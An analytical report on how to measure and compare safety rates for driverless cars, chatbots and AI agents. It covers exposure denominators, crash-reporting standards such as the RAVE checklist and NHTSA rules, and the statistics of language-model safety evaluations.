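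The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised it only to 0.20. When Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from 6–8 a month to nearly zero. The count in the news-based database rose on average over the following six months, so someone relying on it could have concluded that the suspension had made the roads more dangerous.

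Abraham and colleagues also calculated incidents per million miles. The raw count was essentially flat over the full period, with a slope of 0.006 incidents per month (p = 0.775). From December 2020 to November 2024, the only period with mileage data, the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month (p = 0.274). Neither trend is statistically significant.

They suggest that growth in driving, not increasing risk, explains the number of incidents. This is plausible, and the estimated fall in the incident rate is large, at about 1.1 incidents per million miles over four years. But with only 39 incidents in the period, the data are also compatible with no fall.

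The average rate was 1.67 incidents per million miles, from 39 incidents and 23.4 million miles. This divides incidents from many places by miles driven only in California. If half of the incidents happened elsewhere, the Californian rate would be about 0.83. The mileage also leaves out commercial service, because it comes from the state's disengagement reports. Both problems make the rate too high. The second grew as Waymo's commercial service expanded, so it could have hidden part of a real fall in the incident rate.

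Abraham and colleagues note that 1.67 is comparable to the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but advise caution. Their caution is justified because the database includes near misses and software faults but omits most minor collisions.

Mengesha and colleagues used federal crash reports instead of news stories, and estimated mileage for the whole country.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
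|---|---|---|---|
| Federal incident reports | 537 | 1,021 | 1.9 times as many |
| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million | 3.3 times as many |
| Reports per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | 42% lower |

The count nearly doubled while the rate fell by about two-fifths. The reports have better coverage than news stories, but the mileage for 2025 is uncertain. The researchers estimated it by scaling up Waymo's announced mileage using two figures for the company's share of the industry, 49% and 68%, and taking the average. The 49% is a share of miles, but the 68% is a share of crash reports. Using a share of crash reports to estimate mileage assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as the rest of the industry, but crash rates are calculated partly to find out whether that is true.

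Using only the 49% gives roughly 230 million miles for 2025 and a rate of about 4.4, a fall of 54%. Using only the 68% gives roughly 140 million miles and a rate of about 7.5, a fall of about 20%.

The event definition also changed in June 2025, when federal rules dropped many minor crashes. For the rate to stay at 9.4, the old rules would have had to produce over 70% more reports in 2025 at the central mileage estimate, or about 25% more at the lower one. Mengesha and colleagues gave a 91% probability that exposure rose while harm per mile fell. That seems too confident, although a fall in harm per mile is still the most likely explanation.

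### Exposure for chatbots and agents

For chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues defined exposure as the number of conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. This is a better measure than total messages, because requests for recipes, for example, provide no opportunity for this kind of harm. No company publishes the number of these conversations, so the researchers estimated it from OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users and the growth in US users of all chatbots.

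Such conversations rose from an estimated 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Harmful ones rose more slowly, from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to about 33%. By these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation while total harm grew.

The harm estimates are much weaker than the exposure estimates. They come from multiplying the number of conversations by ChatGPT's failure rates in OpenAI's difficult tests, which OpenAI says don't represent average traffic. If all the real failure rates were a tenth as high, the estimates would fall to 240,000 and 400,000 harmful conversations. The trend would still hold, but only if real conversations improved as much as test scores did. The method also applies OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and may respond very differently.

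For some harms, even a rough exposure figure is hard to find. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure to deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of people) from the number of stars, or public bookmarks, on eight GitHub software projects. Between February and September 2025, the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period they examined. But the star count had also grown, so the adjusted risk was close to its long-term average. This adjusted figure is a poor measure of the risk to a potential victim, because a star doesn't show whether someone used the software and many deepfakes are made with other tools.

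An agent's failure rate could be calculated per hour of work, per completed task or per action. In an invented example, agent A needs 20 actions to finish a task and makes a harmful mistake once per 1,000 actions. Agent B works in smaller steps, needs 200 actions for the same task, and makes a harmful mistake once per 5,000 actions. Agent B therefore makes one-fifth as many harmful mistakes per action as agent A, but twice as many per task.

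| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful mistakes per 1,000 actions | 1 | 0.2 |
| Actions per task | 20 | 200 |
| Chance of a harmful mistake per task | 2.0% | 3.9% |

B is five times safer per action but about half as safe per task. A customer who wants a fixed amount of work done should use the rate per task. The rate per action may be more useful to an engineer deciding how often a person should check the agent's work.

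Neither rate accounts for what the agent has permission to do. A wrong action in a test folder and one in a hospital's patient records each count as one mistake, so exposure figures for agents would be more useful if companies reported them separately by level of access. For deliberate attacks, the best denominator would be the number of attempts, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. They classified the trend in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms as unknown, which is more honest than calculating a rate from a few known breaches and an invented number of attempts.

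## Reporting standards for comparable safety claims, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, road-safety researchers have begun to agree on what studies of automated cars' crash rates should report, but the United States still has no national rule requiring companies to report the mileage these studies need. Companies that test language models have less excuse for leaving out exposure, because they choose how many requests to send.

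### The RAVE checklist

In January 2024, researchers from universities, insurers and developers of automated cars met for two days in Washington to discuss how to compare driverless and human crash rates. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) lists fifteen recommendations based on that discussion. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, the study of crashes that have already happened. Four of the paper's fifteen authors worked for Waymo, two for Cruise and one for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries, and none worked for Tesla or a regulator.

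The first five recommendations concern a study's quality and validity, the next five its transparency, and the last five the interpretation of its results. The checklist divides the recommendations into smaller steps and marks most steps as required or recommended. The steps below would have prevented some of the most serious errors in published comparisons.

| Step | Status | Error it prevents |
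|---|---|---|
| Address differences in crash reporting | Required | Comparing every bump of a robotaxi with only the human crashes that reach the police |
| Address differences in exposure | Recommended | Crediting software for driving on easier roads |
| Match the units of the two rates | Required | Counting crashed vehicles for the system but crashes for humans |
| Say whether a human supervised | Required | Using a supervised record as evidence about driverless cars |
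| Account for different causes when applying results for minor crashes to serious ones | Required | Claiming fewer deaths because there were fewer dented bumpers |
| Give events per unit of exposure | Recommended | Misjudging differences in miles per crash |

"Required" means only that researchers should take a step if it applies or the data allow it. Addressing differences in exposure is only recommended, although road mix alone greatly inflated Tesla's early figures. Researchers who can't adjust for these differences must still discuss the bias, which helps careful readers but doesn't correct the headline figure.

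The last step in the table concerns an illusion that psychologists first demonstrated with fuel economy. Equal gains in miles per crash can correspond to different reductions in the crash rate. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both gain 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer. Rates per mile can also be added. Two injury crashes and three damage-only crashes per million miles make five crashes per million miles, while the equivalent figures of 500,000 and 333,000 miles per crash combine to 200,000, which is less obvious.

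Researchers following the checklist should also favour methods that understate a system's safety when it is unclear which method is most accurate. Kusano and colleagues did this in their 7.1-million-mile study of Waymo by treating a crash as police-reported if the federal file had "Yes" or "Unknown" in the field for a police investigation.

This caution is sensible when comparing one company with human drivers, but it can distort comparisons between companies. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance and each has 20 crashes marked "Yes" and 10 marked "Unknown". If the study of the first fleet counts the unknowns and the study of the second doesn't, the first fleet appears to crash 50% more often. Scanlon and colleagues also recommend sensitivity analysis, repeating a calculation under different assumptions. Publishing both totals for each fleet, 20 and 30, would avoid the problem.

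According to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024), the checklist is also meant to help readers judge the quality of studies. It covers Level 4 fleets and leaves aside the complications of a human in the loop. Tesla's customers drive far more miles with driver assistance than any robotaxi fleet drives, so the checklist was not written for the safety claims based on the most miles. Most of its steps would apply to those claims unchanged.

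### What IIHS wants from the federal data

Teoh and colleagues want future researchers to be able to download the federal crash file and use it immediately, as they already can with national databases of human crashes. Their study asks for these changes:

- NHTSA should publish one record per crash, or mark the most complete one. The code that links reports should identify the crash, not the reporting company, because two automated cars can hit each other, as Cruise's did in April and May 2023.
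- Injuries should follow the KABCO scale, and crash types should follow the codes in the national databases.
- Damage should have standard codes, such as "scratched bumper" or "broken glass", because "minor damage" can mean many things.
- Companies should not be allowed to redact an entire narrative.
- Each report should say whether the automation, a human driver or a remote operator was in control immediately before impact. It should also distinguish remote driving from remote advice.
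- Companies should report mileage every month by location, separately for driverless and supervised operation.

Monthly mileage by location would have made the two rough estimates of Waymo's driving in Austin unnecessary. Better records of who was in control would help with the Tesla crashes in which a remote human was driving. States would also have to improve their data. California's police records, for example, often lacked coordinates, so researchers had to match place names to maps by eye.

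Reading every narrative will soon take too long. The IIHS team started with 1,692 records from three and a half years, while NHTSA now expects about 5,425 new reports a year on automated driving systems, about eleven times the earlier annual rate. If three people each spent five minutes on every narrative, they would need a combined 1,360 hours or so a year.

In May 2026, NHTSA replied to such requests that research was not the order's main purpose. It left the reporting requirements unchanged, but promised to consider ways of presenting the data that would help the public and to keep reviewing what companies redact.

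### Waymo's proposals

Five Waymo researchers, including Scanlon and Kusano, urge developers to publish their mileage whether or not a government requires it. Their road-safety conference paper, *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (ESV26-252), also calls for enough detail about where and when the cars drove and about the severity and type of each crash.

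Location matters even within a single city. When one company first tested driverless cars in San Francisco, it used areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After it launched a commercial service, its cars drove mostly in busier districts, and the human crash rate for its mix of streets was over 30% above the county average. Comparing both periods with the county average would have made the cars look safer than they were during testing and more dangerous than they were in commercial service.

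The paper also questions whether quasi-induced exposure, which Jang used in place of mileage, suits automated cars, because it is hard to find a type of crash that reflects exposure equally well for them and for human drivers. IIHS's counts for Waymo allow a rough check. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle twice and were hit 13 times, a ratio of 0.15. Per mile, they hit other vehicles at 0.09 times the human rate. Quasi-induced exposure would have understated Waymo's advantage because other drivers also hit its cars less often per mile, although two crashes are too few to say by how much.

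Scanlon and colleagues recommend that companies and evaluators publish their benchmarks before a fleet has driven far. They should specify the research questions, data sources, crash outcomes and adjustments, and estimate when the fleet will have driven enough miles for a clear result. This prevents a company from trying many comparisons and publishing only the best one. If a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers and its owner makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference.

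Evaluators should also choose the period a study covers before they see the results. The paper describes several options.

| Period | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| One software version | Shows how that version performs | It may never drive enough miles |
| Fixed blocks of mileage | Shows trends, with enough data in each block | A block may mix several versions |
| Rolling window | Emphasizes recent performance | It may also mix versions |
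| Entire history | Has the most data | It responds slowly to recent changes |

A version that drove 10 million miles would have about 13 police-reportable crashes at the rate IIHS found for Waymo. At Waymo's latest rate, it would have about three crashes with an airbag deployment, too few to show reliably that a new version had doubled the risk. The paper therefore sensibly recommends publishing results for several periods.

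It also calls for independent oversight through peer review, data access for outside researchers, or joint studies with credible third parties. By its account, only Waymo had released enough data for rigorous analysis by December 2025. A standard based on these proposals would therefore suit Waymo, which already meets much of it. That is a good reason to let others help write the standard. It only weakly supports rejecting the standard, because the same data would show any decline in Waymo's record.

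### The stalled US mileage rule

In 2025, NHTSA planned a permanent version of the Standing General Order. The law firm Honigman quotes the agency as saying it would consider making companies report "deployed fleet numbers and vehicle miles traveled". The agency argued that the rule would improve safety and transparency, and expected to propose it in November 2025.

In a March report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) listed the automated-driving rulemakings that had changed in the second half of 2025. The list has three new proposals, on lighting, windscreen wipers and defrosters, and gear-shift interlocks, but nothing on crash reporting. In May 2026, NHTSA was still planning the rule and wrote only of what might happen "if a proposed rule is published". It also sought to renew its approval to collect crash reports, without mileage, for three more years. In July, Teoh and colleagues found that there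 was still no national requirement to report mileage.

NHTSA objected that requiring companies to report mileage would change the order's focus and give them more work, and said it can request mileage when it investigates a company. Getting mileage this way may be enough for an investigator, but it doesn't help passengers, insurers or city councils compare fleets. The agency's own 2025 plan is a good answer to its objection.

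The carmakers' position is also inconsistent. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most vehicles sold in the United States, complains that the federal data lack context because nobody has normalized them by fleet size or miles. But it asks NHTSA to stop collecting reports on driver assistance and to drop crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, and does not offer mileage data. The first change would remove about 41% of the new reports NHTSA expects each year. The agency refused because the driver assistance reports had informed many of its investigations.

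The Alliance would support a national database if it replaced separate reporting to states and cities. NHTSA also wants to replace what it calls a patchwork of state rules. California requires monthly mileage reports, so a national system that replaced state reports without including mileage would leave the public with less information than it has now.

Consumer Reports (2026) supports extending the federal order but wants to close a gap in it. A manufacturer must report only the crashes it learns about. Ford used data from its cars to monitor its BlueCruise driver-assistance system but hadn't designed this monitoring to transmit crash data. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators contacted it a month later.

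Adding mileage without fixing this gap in crash detection could make comparisons worse. If two carmakers' customers each had 100 serious crashes in a billion miles, but one company detected all 100 and the other only 20, the second would appear five times safer. Consumer Reports proposes requiring any company able to monitor its vehicles to find and report their crashes, which would keep companies from appearing safer because they don't look for crashes.

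### International rules and industry standards

International rules still differ on which crashes to attribute to a system. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, UN Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to report a safety-critical event if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. Tesla uses the same window in its safety reports, while NHTSA's crash-reporting order in the US uses 30 seconds. The Alliance wants NHTSA to adopt five seconds so that the rules match. NHTSA kept 30, arguing that people need time to take over and may not know whether the system is still on.

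Companies could make the dispute over cutoff times less important by publishing how long before each crash the system was last active. If it was last active within the five seconds before 50 crashes and between five and 30 seconds before another 8, readers could count either 50 or 58, as long as they applied the same cutoff to every company.

A UN working party has also proposed a draft global regulation on automated driving systems, and NHTSA has asked for public comments on the draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing TS 25536, a specification for studies of crashes that have already happened. Scanlon and colleagues, writing when this work was still at an early stage, say the RAVE checklist helped prompt it. ISO's existing standard on assessing crash-avoidance technology, ISO 21934,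 covers predictions made before a technology goes on sale.

For descriptions of where a system can operate, the checklist refers researchers to documents from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group whose best practices SAE publishes, and from the British Standards Institution. Shared terms for road types and weather would make exposure tables easier to compare, but a description of permitted conditions doesn't show how many miles a fleet drove in each. A company might truthfully say that its cars can drive in heavy rain even if they have done so for only 1,000 miles.

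### What an AI evaluation needs to report

Language model tests need the same information in different units. The event definition is the policy the judge applies, and the exposure is the number of requests and the number of attempts at each. The reported model version should include the system prompt, since safety instructions in it can change the results.

A failure rate also needs a confidence interval. If a model fails on 20 of 400 requests, its measured rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.1% to 7.6%. But suppose the 400 requests are 40 requests, each worded in ten ways, and the model fails on either all ten wordings of a request or none. The test then has only 40 independent results and 2 failures, so the interval is about 0.6% to 17%. Readers can't tell which interval applies unless the company explains how it built the test.

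Detecting a small improvement requires a large test. If each model gets a separate set of requests, a researcher would need about 6,700 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 4%. Giving both models the same requests can greatly reduce this number, because the comparison depends only on the requests where their results differ. In the best case, where the safer model never fails on a request that the other handles well, about 800 requests would be enough.

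Companies should also publish how often the judge catches harmful answers and how often it wrongly flags harmless ones. Readers could then estimate the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the two systems had measured rates of 60% and 46%. The formula gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) for the first and (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) for the second, so both have a true rate of 50%.

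The correction is much less reliable for very safe models. With a measured rate of 5.1%, a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the estimated true rate is about 0.1%. If the false-alarm rate were 4.9%, the estimate would double to about 0.2%. For such models, people should check the flagged answers by hand.

### A short reporting form

The form below combines these proposals. It has separate rows for the system's event definition and the benchmark's because a mismatch between them is easy to miss in prose. The two columns show IIHS's result for Waymo (68% fewer crashes) and Tesla's US headline figure from November 2025 (seven times fewer major collisions).

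| Field | IIHS on Waymo | Tesla on FSD |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition, system | Crash that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police | Deployment of an airbag or other non-reversible restraint, with FSD active in the last five seconds |
| Event definition, benchmark | Police-reported crash | Vehicle in a police-reported crash from which a passenger vehicle was towed |
| System's event count | 64 | 715 |
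| Exposure | 49.96 million driverless miles | Over 3.6 billion supervised miles |
| Exposure by condition | By city and year. **Blank** for speed limit, weather and time of day | Highways and other roads. **Blank** for weather, traffic and time of day |
| Benchmark rate | 4.06 per million miles, same urban areas and years, no freeways | 1.43 per million miles, all US vehicles and roads |
| Exclusions | Private property, manual driving, events that weren't crashes, and crashes too minor to report, with counts | Crashes more than five seconds after FSD was last active. Count **blank** |
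| Uncertainty | Rate ratio 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40). **Blank** for coding errors | **Blank** |
| Software and hardware version | **Blank** | **Blank** |

Tesla's missing uncertainty estimate is the least serious gap, since readers can calculate most of it themselves. Random variation in 715 collisions gives a range of about 6.8 to 7.9 around the ratio of 7.3, ignoring uncertainty in the US average. The different event definitions matter much more. Counting airbag crashes on both sides of the comparison would reduce the ratio to a little over two, so even a nearly complete form can describe an unfair comparison.

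Most blanks in the IIHS column exist because nobody publishes the data. Waymo's software changed during the three and a half years of the study, but companies may keep the software version confidential in federal reports.

The form also works for language models. In the exposure field, a company would have to specify whether a figure such as Claude Fable 5's 0.41% prompt-injection rate is a share of attempts or of scenarios.

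### Trade secrets and cost

Companies may reasonably worry that detailed mileage would reveal where they plan to expand or how often they change their software. NHTSA says federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information. Some crash narratives in the IIHS study were blank. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details need protection but argues that what happened in a crash on a public road should rarely be secret.

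Most of the form doesn't require sensitive details. Since late 2024, Waymo has published its mileage broken down by map squares of about one square kilometre, which is enough to match human crash rates to its routes without tracing individual trips. A company could also label its software releases A, B and C and give their dates without revealing what changed.

For more sensitive data, companies could use a trusted intermediary. In a partnership called PARTS, carmakers that account for nearly 70% of the US market provide data on driver assistance to the government through the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, which protects their identities and intellectual property. PARTS reports estimate how well the technology works across many brands. But buyers can't learn which company is safer from a system that hides each company's identity, so it could supplement public mileage figures but not replace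 them.

Mileage reporting appears to add only a modest amount of work. NHTSA estimates that the current order takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version. If each of the 67 expected reporters of automated driving systems spent two hours a month on mileage, the total would rise by 1,608 hours, or about 8%. Including the 43 expected reporters of driver-assistance crashes would bring the increase to about 14%. Setting up the reports would take more work at first, especially for carmakers that don't already collect mileage from customers' cars.

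The Alliance has a stronger case about the time crash reports take. It says companies must examine every crash they hear about to find the few they have to report, and that NHTSA's estimate leaves out this work. Manufacturers sent the agency about 18,000 claims and notices a year under a separate programme from 2018 to 2022. If checking each one took half an hour, that would add 9,000 hours a year, nearly half of NHTSA's estimate for the whole order. But that time would go to finding crashes, and dividing them by miles would add little to it.

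### Measures that become targets

Once a crash rate affects permits or sales, companies have an incentive to improve the number without making their driving safer. A robotaxi company could send its cars to easier streets or have a remote human take over just before a likely crash. It could also settle minor claims quietly so that fewer crashes are reported to the police.

Several fields in the form would make these tactics less effective. Mileage by district would show a move to easier streets, and a 30-second window would still count a crash after a late takeover. Airbag deployments and serious injuries are harder to hide than minor contacts. Publishing benchmarks in advance would make it harder for a company to change the definition after a bad quarter. A company could still overstate its mileage, so someone outside the company needs to check the figures.

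Scanlon and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could check companies' analyses. NHTSA declined to require outside verification of crash reports because it would delay urgent information and add to companies' work. Instead, the agency compares the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints. Delay is a reasonable objection for a report due within five days of a fatal crash, but not for monthly mileage, which an auditor could check once a year.

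### Dangerous defects behind a good rate

A fleet can have a good overall crash rate and still have a specific dangerous defect, as Koopman has argued. If a new fault had added five crashes, all with children near schools, to Waymo's 64 in the IIHS study, the rate ratio would have risen only from 0.32 to 0.34, a change from 68% to 66% fewer crashes.

Airbags have a large overall benefit but have also posed a specific danger. Scanlon and colleagues cite a federal estimate that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the United States between 1975 and 2017, and a count of 320 deaths attributed to airbag deployments up to the start of 2009. Early designs could harm people who sat too close or in the wrong position. The overall benefit justified keeping airbags in cars, but the defect still needed to be addressed, and engineers later changed the designs to reduce the risk.

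In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The company, which had claimed a lower crash rate than human drivers, stopped driverless operation that month. Even an accurate crash rate would not have shown how the car would behave with a person underneath it.

Separate rates for each type of crash would reveal some defects, but only after enough crashes had happened. Waymo's three crashes with cyclists in the IIHS study were compatible with a rate anywhere from 62% lower than that of human drivers to nearly four times as high. For rarer situations, investigators have to read individual reports and engineers have to test the behaviour directly. This is the best argument for keeping NHTSA's crash reports even if mileage becomes public, and for not treating a low rate as a defence when an investigation finds a fault.

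The Office of Management and Budget's 2026 regulatory agenda lists a plan for NHTSA to identify driving skills that automated cars must demonstrate in repeatable tests. NHTSA would also identify measures to predict and track the safety outcomes linked to each skill. The agency scheduled a first request for public comment for October 2026. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Testing whether a car stops for a child can reveal a failure before anyone gets hurt, but tests cover only the situations that testers think to include.
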